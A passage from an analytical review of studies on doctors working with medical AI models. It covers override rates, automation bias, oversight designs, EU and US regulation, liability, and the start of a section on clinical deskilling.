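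The weights can also make the doctor's overall effect worse. Suppose instead that the 20 corrections are needless stays she prevents, and that the 28.5 spoiled answers include three patients with heart attacks whom she sends home. She then prevents 20 needless stays but causes harm equivalent to 55.5 of them.

In the London study of breast screening, arbitrators dismissed 2,307 false alarms and 93 women with cancer, so 96% of the overrides were right. But if one missed cancer is as bad as 200 needless recalls, the rate used earlier, dismissing those 93 women did as much harm as 18,600 needless recalls, and the overrides prevented only 2,307. If a recall would have found only the 13 cancers that screening detected at the time, the harm equals 2,600 needless recalls, which is close to the number prevented. Whether the overrides did more good than harm therefore depends on how bad a missed cancer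 is and how many of the cancers the clinic would have found.

### What happened in the experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They divided each difference by the spread of scores so that studies with different measures could be combined. The pairs did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium-to-large gain by the usual conventions, but worse by 0.23, a small loss, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

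The average loss combines gains and losses. The pair beat both the person and the AI by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One research team in the meta-analysis found both patterns using the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate in each task. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, but 81% alone and 90% with the AI at identifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

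This is the main evidence for the claim that a doctor makes a better model perform worse, and on average it supports that claim. But most of the experiments were not medical, and the results varied widely. The standard is also slightly harsh on the pair, because when a person and an AI are about equally good, the one that scores higher in a given experiment was probably a bit lucky, and the pair has to beat that score.

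Campagner and colleagues counted overrides in seven medical studies. Doctors answered alone, saw the model's answer, and then gave a final answer. The percentages are shares of correct answers.

| Task | Doctors alone | Model alone | Together | Model's errors corrected | Model's correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 of 306 | 249 of 1,242 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 of 252 | 102 of 588 |
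| Bleeding risk on bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 of 852 | 702 of 4,297 |
| Small bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 of 860 | 360 of 3,620 |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 of 64 | 25 of 224 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 of 869 | 360 of 3,467 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 of 2,865 | 424 of 7,715 |

Working with the model improved the doctors' results in all seven studies, but the pair beat the model alone only in the last three. Those were also the only three in which doctors alone did better than the model, though on spine X-rays they led by only a point. The spine and colorectal studies used real AI systems, while the other five used simulated ones, which may not make the kinds of mistakes that doctors learn to recognise.

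In the knee study, the doctor and model together scored 77%, but they would have scored 95% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either had it. Only the doctor was right in 223 readings, and only the model was right in 284. The pair fell short mostly because doctors kept their own wrong answer in 238 of those 284 readings.

Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages doctors from correcting it. The counts don't fit that description very well. In the four studies where doctor and model together did worse than the model alone, doctors overruled the model too much. They kept a wrong answer more often than they switched to the model's right one, and they seldom gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a similar result from a radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which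 people discounted the AI when it was right.

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a larger review of 52 studies in clinical settings, also found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity is rare. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they answered before seeing the output. All seven studies in the table had doctors answer first, so they may understate what a doctor and a model can do together. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. This supports the weaker claim that AI improves clinicians' performance, but it is little evidence of complementarity, because juniors have more room to improve and may have less to add.

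### Doctors with a language model

Much of this debate began with a 2024 study in which Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases drawn from real patients and scored their reasoning. The median score was 76% for doctors using GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Doctors gained almost nothing from using the model, but about a third of them had never used generative AI before, and nobody had designed the model to work with a doctor.

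Several of the same researchers then tried to close the gap by changing how doctors and the model worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave the same cases to 70 doctors and instructed GPT-4 to act as a partner. The doctor and the model each analysed the case. The model then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. The doctor could question it before giving a final answer. The researchers randomised doctors to see the model's analysis either before or after giving their own.

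| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors, then the model | 82% |
| The model, then doctors | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both arrangements clearly beat the doctors' unaided answers. The model alone scored highest, but its lead was small enough to be due to chance, and its score rests on only 30 responses. The trial doesn't show that a doctor and a model together beat the model alone, or that adding a doctor did harm. It does show that involving a doctor need not produce the 16-point gap seen in the 2024 study, since the cases and scoring were the same and the model was about as accurate as before. Some of the improvement may have come from the doctors' experience, as only about 8% were new to generative AI.

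When doctors answered before seeing the model's analysis and again afterward, their decisions about the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 36% of cases and got worse in 8%. The 8% compares doctors' final answers with their own first answers, so it counts the cases in which the model's analysis misled them. To measure how often doctors wrongly overrode the model, we would need to compare their final answers with the model's.

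The order also affected the model's answers. Everett and colleagues had told the model to disregard the doctor's diagnoses, but in a sample of cases where the doctor entered them first, the model's list contained all three 48% of the time. When the model went first, its list contained all three in 3% of cases. A second opinion from a model that has seen the doctor's answers has some of the same weakness as a second mammography reading by someone who has seen the first reader's result.

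There are too few other studies of language models to settle the question. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten studies up to June 2025 that met their criteria. On combined scores for diagnosis and management, doctors with a model did 4.9 points better than doctors without one. That figure comes from two studies, and the predicted range for a new study runs from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the model alone, the doctor and model together did not always beat it.

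In some tests, doctors and language models do better together than either does alone, especially where the doctors are strong. *HeartAgent* (2026) compared a cardiology system with two cardiologists on 100 patients' notes. The right diagnosis was among the top three in 65.0% of cases for the cardiologists, 59.7% for the system, and 77.3% for the cardiologists with the system's help. In an endocrinology test, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that when doctors changed their minds after seeing the model's answer, they corrected a mistake more often than they made one. The model sometimes attributed high blood calcium to cancer when the real cause was immobility. A doctor who has seen the patient lying in bed for weeks might well catch that error.

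### Designs that an average can hide

The doctors in these experiments nearly always made the final decision, but a hospital could instead combine the two opinions by giving points to each diagnosis according to its rank. Suppose a doctor thinks a breathless patient most likely has a blood clot in the lung, with pneumonia second, while the model ranks heart failure first and pneumonia second. If a first choice earns three points and a second choice two, pneumonia wins with four points, although neither ranked it first.

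Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested pooling diagnoses from doctors and language models on more than 2,000 written cases, for which doctors had submitted 40,000 lists of diagnoses. They asked five models for lists and combined the answers by computer. According to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, groups that mixed doctors and models were more accurate than single doctors, single models, groups of doctors or groups of models. Even one doctor paired with one model beat either alone.

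Doctors in this study had something to add to the models, so the losses in other experiments probably come from how doctors use a model's answer. But no doctor in the study saw a model's answer or treated a patient. Pooling also saves no time, because the doctor has to work through every case before the computer can combine her answer with the model's.

Doctors might also learn to use a model better if they found out when it was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro's meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which people were told the correct answer after each case. Human–AI pairs tended to do better in those conditions, most clearly when the AI also explained its answers. Pairs given explanations but no feedback did worse than the better partner alone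 by 0.31, while pairs given both did better by an estimated 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero.

None of these experiments randomly assigned who got feedback, so the difference could have other causes. Feedback also arrives much more slowly in cancer screening than in an experiment with bird photographs, but a hospital could give doctors a few hundred old cases with known outcomes before they start working with a model.

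A doctor and a model can also divide the work. Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro's meta-analysis assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. On average, pairs in those experiments did slightly better than either alone, but the estimate is very imprecise. *RareLens* (2026), a study of AI for rare diseases, cites earlier work in which pairs gained most when the model first gathered and organised information and a clinician then reviewed it.

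A hospital could also limit when a doctor may overrule the model. In the worked case, suppose she may do so only if she can point to information the model did not have, such as an earlier scan or a remark by the patient. Suppose this rule reduces the share of the model's errors that she corrects from 40% to 25%, and the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrides from 3% to 1%. She would then correct 12.5 cases and introduce errors in 9.5, so the pair would beat the model alone by three cases. These figures are invented, but a trial of such a rule would be simple to run.

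### Curated cases and real patients

Doctors can contribute information as well as judgement, but most of these experiments don't let them. The doctor and the model read the same written case, prepared by someone who has already talked to the patient and decided which details matter. Robert Wachter, whose objections Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), accepts that AI will often beat doctors when it has "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he points out that patients usually don't know which facts are important. In a study from Oxford, language models did much worse at diagnosis when members of the public described a case to them than when they received the full written case.

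Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the people in the Oxford study were describing someone else's illness. One participant read that the patient had the worst headache of their life and told the model about a "bad headache". They argue that a real patient would not have made that mistake. This is a fair criticism of the study, but it only partly answers the objection, because real patients also forget things, play down symptoms and leave out facts that seem irrelevant to them. AMIE's high ratings for taking a history are more relevant, though its patients were actors with a prepared case.

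Their best evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real online visits. An AI questioned each patient and recommended treatment, and then a doctor who had access to the recommendations saw the patient. Reviewers judged the AI's recommendations better than the doctors'. Because the visits were real, the result does not depend on cases written up in advance. However, some doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations, so the study may partly compare the AI with doctors who ignored it.

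Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out further limits. The visits were for simple complaints, mostly coughs and urinary symptoms, and the reviewers could tell which recommendations came from the AI. In 21% of cases, the AI's confidence was too low for it to recommend anything. The results therefore support deferral more than they support using AI alone in a clinic where patients may have any complaint.

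A reader who commented on a post by the oncologist Vinay Prasad took the objection further. In a curated case the facts are complete and true, so the doctor has nothing to correct. In a real clinic the record may contain an old mistake that every later note has copied, and the doctor may be the only one who checks. If so, experiments with written cases would underestimate what doctors add, though only testing could show by how much. Doctors can also copy the mistake. A fair test would give the doctor and the model the same messy record and the same chance to question the patient.

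### Results for patients

Documenting better diagnoses doesn't always make patients healthier, even in real clinics. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care in which a language model helped clinicians document better diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

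One of the largest studies of doctors overruling AI in practice has the same difficulty. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Either they had learned to use the software well or they had stopped checking it so carefully, and the agreement rates can't show which. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. Unless their patients or their copies of the software differed a great deal, some of them must have been rejecting too many flags or too few.

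When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, a radiologist and the software both found no clot in 54% of later scans within 30 days. This may mean many overrides were mistakes, but treatment can also clear a clot in that time, and patients who have a second scan are not typical. Deaths did not change as the hospitals introduced the software, while each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled. That is reassuring about safety, but the hospitals never let the software work alone, so the study can't show whether it would have done better without the radiologists.

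Emanuel concedes that too few studies have taken place in real clinics, and blames the unsettled rules for AI that works alone. Southwick quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol, who concluded that the case for AI over doctors "remains unproven". Both could be right, because regulators are reluctant to approve AI that works without a doctor until trials show it is safe, and researchers find it hard to run those trials without approval. Pilots such as Utah's could help if they also measured patients' health.

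Wachter's remaining disagreement is about what doctors do besides diagnose and choose treatments, which he thinks patients will continue to value even when AI is more accurate. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that accuracy matters more, since by one estimate American doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. Prasad, who finds it plausible that doctors will make AI's decisions worse, adds that a nurse with good bedside manner, rather than a specialist, could comfort the patient while AI handled the diagnosis. The phrase "human in the loop" conflates two separate questions, whether a patient has a person with her throughout her care and whether that person can overrule the model.

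### When the model changes

Nearly all the results on pairing doctors with models come from models worse than those now available to hospitals. This strengthens the claim that AI is better than doctors at some tasks, but its effect on the pair is less clear. A better model leaves fewer errors for a doctor to catch, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. But its confidence estimates may also be more accurate, which would help the doctor decide when to step in.

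A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor's review that helped with one model will help with the next. In the worked case, suppose an upgrade cuts the model's errors from 50 to 10 per 1,000 cases, and the doctor still corrects 40% of its errors and overturns 3% of its correct answers. The net number of errors her review adds per 1,000 cases then rises from 8.5 to 25.7, even though patients are better off overall than before the upgrade. To find out whether her review is doing harm, the hospital would have to record the doctor's first answer, the model's answer and the final decision for each case, then check later which was right.

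## Human oversight: when a reviewing doctor catches errors

A hospital might keep its doctors' reviews even after finding that they were adding errors, because catching errors is only one purpose of oversight. Oversight also makes a doctor answerable for the result and gives the patient someone to question. If a doctor signs a model's report without noticing that it missed a fracture, the patient can still ask her to go through the X-ray with him, or complain to the licensing board.

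Catching errors and answering patients' questions call for different arrangements. To catch errors, a doctor has to look at each case before anyone acts on it, which is expensive. A doctor can answer questions after the result is out, and only some patients will have any. In the later phases of Utah's prescription pilot, for example, patients can ask for a doctor, but no doctor checks most renewals.

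Making a doctor answerable for the AI's mistakes seems easiest to arrange, since it takes only a name on a form, but it is unfair to a doctor who had no real chance of catching them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Blaming the doctor also gives the hospital less reason to improve the software it chose or the pace of work it set.

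Rules that require a "human in the loop" usually rely on the human to catch errors. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality research, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a model labels a chest X-ray normal when there is a small tumour behind the heart. To catch the error, a radiologist needs the images as well as the model's report, and preferably some earlier images too. She needs time to search them, the skill to recognise a faint tumour, and the authority to change the report without first persuading anyone else. Over the following months, she also needs feedback on which of her decisions were right, or she won't learn when to distrust the model.

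Automation bias can stop a reviewing doctor from catching errors. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, describes two forms. In an error of omission, the doctor misses a problem because the model raised no alert. In an error of commission, she abandons a correct judgement because the model's output contradicts it.

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of radiologists relying too heavily on software when reading mammograms. In one, a radiologist in a busy session misses a small mass and signs off the mammogram as negative because the software has marked nothing. In the other, a radiologist notices faint spikes at the edge of a lump, which suggest cancer, but reports it as probably benign because the software gives it a low score. More time might have helped the first radiologist,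 but it would not have helped the second, who had already seen the evidence and deferred to the software.

Algorithm aversion leads to the opposite error, in which the reviewer overrides correct advice. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Feedback can therefore make doctors too distrustful of a model if they hear about its memorable mistakes but never about the routine cases it got right.

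A good model makes the reviewer's job harder because its errors are rare. Suppose a radiologist reviews 50 reports a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. She will see an error about once every four working weeks, or 11 times a year. It is hard for her to keep searching carefully for something so rare, and hard for her manager to justify the time. She also gets little practice at recognising the model's mistakes, and the hospital cannot easily tell how good she is at it. If she catches 7 of the 11 errors, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 85%, and even that range assumes someone later found the errors she missed.

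A hospital could plant errors among the reports, much as airports add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. With one planted error in every 100 reports, the radiologist would see one every two days and could learn at once whether she had caught it. The hospital would have to make the errors realistic and ensure that none reached a patient.

To help reviewers, developers often have the model explain its answers. A mark on an X-ray is useful because the radiologist can look at the marked spot. A language model's written reasoning is less reliable because it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Greengrass argues that the explanation is another output the doctor has to check. A useful explanation would show which evidence separates the likely diagnoses and what information is missing. Even then, a doctor in the middle of an urgent procedure may have no time to read it.

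### When the advice is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on automation bias in mammography. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suspicion category that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the categories wrong. When the suggested category was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct one about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced only about 46%. The scoring was fairly strict, however, because a radiologist who picked a neighbouring category could be marked wrong even if the woman's care would have been the same.

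Qazi and colleagues found a similar effect with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In mid-2025 they gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

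Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

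Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that bad information ordinarily has this effect, and that doctors would also do worse if a laboratory sent them the wrong blood results or a trusted colleague gave them a wrong opinion. This is a good objection because the trial had no group that received the same errors from a human colleague, so it can't show that doctors trust a machine too much. It also had no group without advice. If doctors would have scored 75% on these cases without advice, then good advice raised their scores by 10 points and flawed advice lowered them by only 2. Most of the 14-point difference would then reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from flawed advice.

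The trial still matters to a hospital that relies on doctors to catch a model's errors. Whatever the reason, these doctors let through many serious mistakes, despite their training and having more than 12 minutes for each case. To find out how often advice overturns a correct judgement, researchers have to record the doctor's answer before showing her the advice. Everett and colleagues did that in the trial described earlier, but they did not plant errors, so we can learn little from their results about how doctors cope when the model is wrong.

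Qazi's group then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, and three of its six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher (range 1.4 to 13.9) than those who saw only the recommendations.

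The traffic light gives the doctor a second source of evidence and helps her decide where to spend her time. It may work less well outside an experiment, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has planted more easily than one that language models tend to make themselves. If all three raters make the same mistake, the light turns green and the doctor has even less reason to check.

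### Telling doctors who is responsible

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether doctors check a model more carefully when they alone will answer for the result. They excluded nine of their 105 doctors for failing attention checks. The other 96 diagnosed ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. Doctors gave a diagnosis for each case before seeing advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise it if the model's diagnosis differed.

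The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to four groups. One group read that they bore full responsibility, and another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third group saw prompts about responsibility when they disagreed with the model. The fourth was a control group.

| Instructions | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt at each disagreement | 71.7% | 4 points |
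| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Control | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 38 points |

Full responsibility made no difference to accuracy. Shared responsibility may have lowered it, although the difference from the control group could be due to chance. The prompts raised accuracy by 12.5 points (range 4.3 to 20.7). Doctors' first answers were about equally accurate in every group, so the instructions must have affected how they used the advice. Doctors who shared responsibility changed their answers about as often as those who saw the prompts, but their final answers were correct much less often.

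The trial had 24 doctors in each group and ten cases per doctor, so its results need repeating before a hospital relies on them. The doctors faced no real patients or lawsuits, and a prompt that works for ten cases may become a nuisance after a thousand. Even so, the trial is some evidence against the idea that blame keeps doctors alert. Doctors who know they are responsible still need to know which decisions to check again.

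### Before, after, or only when they disagree

If the doctor records her opinion before she sees the model's, the hospital gets a judgement that the model has not influenced and a record of who was right. But she has to work through every case in full, and she may become attached to her answer, as many doctors did in the knee scan study described earlier.

Showing the model's opinion first saves time because the doctor can start from a draft, and in Everett's trial this order had slightly better results than having doctors answer first. But the doctor may look for evidence that supports the draft. This is more dangerous when the model has missed something, since the report gives her no sign of where to look. The best order may therefore depend on the task. Seeing "normal" first is riskier for a radiologist searching for a faint tumour than seeing a list of possible diagnoses is for a GP choosing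 between them.

A hospital can also reserve the second look for cases in which the doctor and the model disagree. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a doctor alone would make 120 errors and a model 50, and that they give the same wrong answer in 20. They will disagree about 130 cases, so a reviewer will examine 130 cases instead of 1,000 but won't see the 20 shared errors. The model is right in 100 of the disagreements, and a reviewer who knows this will be tempted to side with it automatically. A reviewer who doesn't know it may side with the doctor out of habit, as London's arbitrators sometimes did when they dismissed cancers that the model had found.

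Reviewing disagreements does not save the first doctor any time, because she still has to form an opinion on all 1,000 cases. To save her time, a hospital has to let the model do the first stage and have a doctor approve the result.

### Signing off a model's interview

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested such an arrangement with a version of AMIE, the Google system described earlier. This version questions patients by text but may not offer a diagnosis or treatment advice. A second program screens each reply and rewrites any that contain either. AMIE then writes up the case, with a proposed diagnosis and plan and a draft message to the patient. Later, an experienced primary care doctor reads the write-up and the transcript, makes any edits she wants, and either sends the message or asks to see the patient.

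The study used 60 scenarios played by actors. For comparison, doctors with up to about five years' experience interviewed the same actors under the same rules, as did a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The overseeing doctors did not know whether a person or AMIE had written the notes.

| | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
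| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

The overseers' edits improved the diagnostic part of AMIE's notes in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Independent doctors rated the overseers' decisions favourably in only half of AMIE's cases, and most of their criticisms were of the editing. AMIE's diagnoses probably left less to correct, and the overseers had little information to correct them with. They had the transcript but had not met the patient, and AMIE had asked about only 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, so the transcript lacked answers about the rest. Automation bias in the usual sense can't explain the poor edits, because the overseers did not know which notes came from a machine.

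Overseeing AMIE took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. A clinic might therefore accept this kind of oversight because it keeps a doctor answerable for the care, and because the overseer can ask to see a patient whose notes worry her. But the comparison with human clinicians favours AMIE, because they were interviewing by text under rules designed for an AI system. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

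### A model that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, AI checks the clinician's work instead. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult, based on GPT-4o, reviews an officer's notes as she types them, but she makes every decision. A green tick means the tool found no problems. A yellow bell offers advice she can ignore, and a red alert opens a warning she has to acknowledge before going on.

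This arrangement avoids several of the problems of human review. The officer examines the patient and forms her own view first, so she keeps practising those skills. The tool reviews every visit without tiring and costs about four cents a patient. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that it had helped her spot a child's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at Penda, which randomly gave the tool to about half of its officers. Doctors who did not know which officers had the tool rated the notes from a sample of visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed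 only modestly on whether it contained an error.

At first, many officers ignored the alerts. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, although only officers with the tool could see the warnings. The tool was sometimes slow, and some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the drugs. Penda made the software faster, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. During the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance.

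The Kenyan trial mentioned earlier, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), took place at the same clinics and measured whether patients got better. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate instead favored the tool, with about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Officers with the tool again wrote better notes.

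Experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions about the alerts unjustified. The earlier study suggests practical explanations for this apparent algorithm aversion, such as a slow computer or a patient who has already left the room. Officers received no extra encouragement to use the tool, so the trial may understate what coaching could achieve.

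Ignored alerts are one reason better notes might not lead to healthier patients. Another is that about 98% of patients recovered without a treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. A third possibility is that the notes improved more than the care did. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this third possibility at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic then saw each patient independently, and later compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

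The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said they found the feedback helpful. But the on-site doctors, who had seen the patients, noticed little or no improvement. For 59 of the patients, senior doctors also judged the plans from the written records. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. For the same patients, the on-site doctors found errors in 93% of the original plans, and the rate fell by only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The senior doctors may have been better at foreseeing long-term harm, especially from high blood pressure, or the model may have produced plans that read well but fitted the patient no better.

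The model in Nigeria received only the health worker's notes, so it had no independent evidence. Its recommendations were about as likely to move a plan's tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's as towards them. The workers followed a third of its recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. In one case, the recommendation was to treat the patient for malaria only after a positive test, but the worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The check failed, although the drug was right because the patient did have malaria.

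Clinicians in Kenya mostly received good advice but often did not follow it, while those in Nigeria received mixed advice and could not tell the good from the bad. A clinic considering such a tool should find out which problem it would have, because coaching officers to follow alerts makes sense only if the alerts are nearly always right.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

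These duties cover some of what a reviewer needs, but they do not require a minimum time for each case or feedback on her past decisions. Results from the trained doctors in Qazi's trial suggest that awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard.

The duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that July, with effect from 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. The duties could change again before then, because the European Commission has proposed making the EU's medical device rules the main framework for medical AI, in place of the AI Act (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

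Under a 2016 American law, software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the exemption matters more for language models than for mammography software. The Food and Drug Administration relaxed its reading of the law in its January 2026 guidance on decision support. The agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption.

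The exemption depends on the doctor being able to check the software's reasoning. She can look up the guideline if a tool applies a published one, but with a language model she may have only the model's own account of its reasoning, which Greengrass warns may not be faithful. A single recommendation also gives her fewer alternatives to compare, and someone has to decide that only one option is appropriate before she reviews anything.

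### Who is liable

Patients can sue the hospital or the software company as well as the doctor. A new EU directive counts software as a product and is due to cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a patient will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. In the United States, a company can often argue that its duty was to warn the doctor, who was supposed to use her own judgement. Liu and Wu note that the individual clinician currently often bears most of the liability.

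An American patient who sues a doctor generally has to show that the care fell below what a reasonable doctor would have provided. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) applied this standard to doctors who use AI. If a doctor departs from usual care because a model gave wrong advice, and the patient is harmed, the doctor is likely to be liable. A doctor who rejects correct advice and gives usual care probably is not liable, even though the patient would have done better with the model's advice. The safest course for doctors is therefore to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, so advice that is better than usual practice goes unused.

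Juries may judge radiologists differently once AI is common. In a mock-jury experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), people were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if AI had flagged it. A radiologist who knows this may recall a healthy woman to avoid leaving a record of having dismissed a flag. In London, more such caution would have meant recalling some of the women with cancer whom arbitrators wrongly cleared, but also many of the healthy women they cleared.

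## Deskilling: whether practising doctors lose skills they had

A doctor can catch a model's mistakes only if she could have done the work without it. If regular use of the model erodes that ability, doctors kept on as reviewers may, after some years, no longer be able to review its work well. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

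Deskilling is the loss of a skill a clinician already had. It differs from never-skilling, in which a trainee never acquires the skill, and from mis-skilling, in which someone picks up a model's errors. Greengrass notes that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career, so an experienced doctor might get worse through either deskilling or mis-skilling.

### What would demonstrate it

To show deskilling, researchers have to measure how the same doctors perform without the model, before they start using it and again after months or years of use. Comparing users with non-users only once isn't enough, because weaker doctors may be keener to adopt the model. Researchers also need the same two measurements from doctors who never used it. If users go from finding disease in 30% of patients to 26%, and doctors who never had the model go from 30% to 28%, the model accounts for two percentage points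 of the users' fall and something else for the other two.

Errors that doctors make while looking at a model's output don't count as evidence of deskilling. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, the radiologists who accepted incorrect suspicion categories showed automation bias, but they might have read the same images well without the software.

The timing of the second measurement also matters, because a test given the day after the hospital removes the software may not distinguish reduced attention from lost skill. A doctor who is used to having help may score badly that day because they are paying less attention, then recover within a week. A doctor who has forgotten what a flat polyp looks like would also score badly, but would need retraining.

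### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

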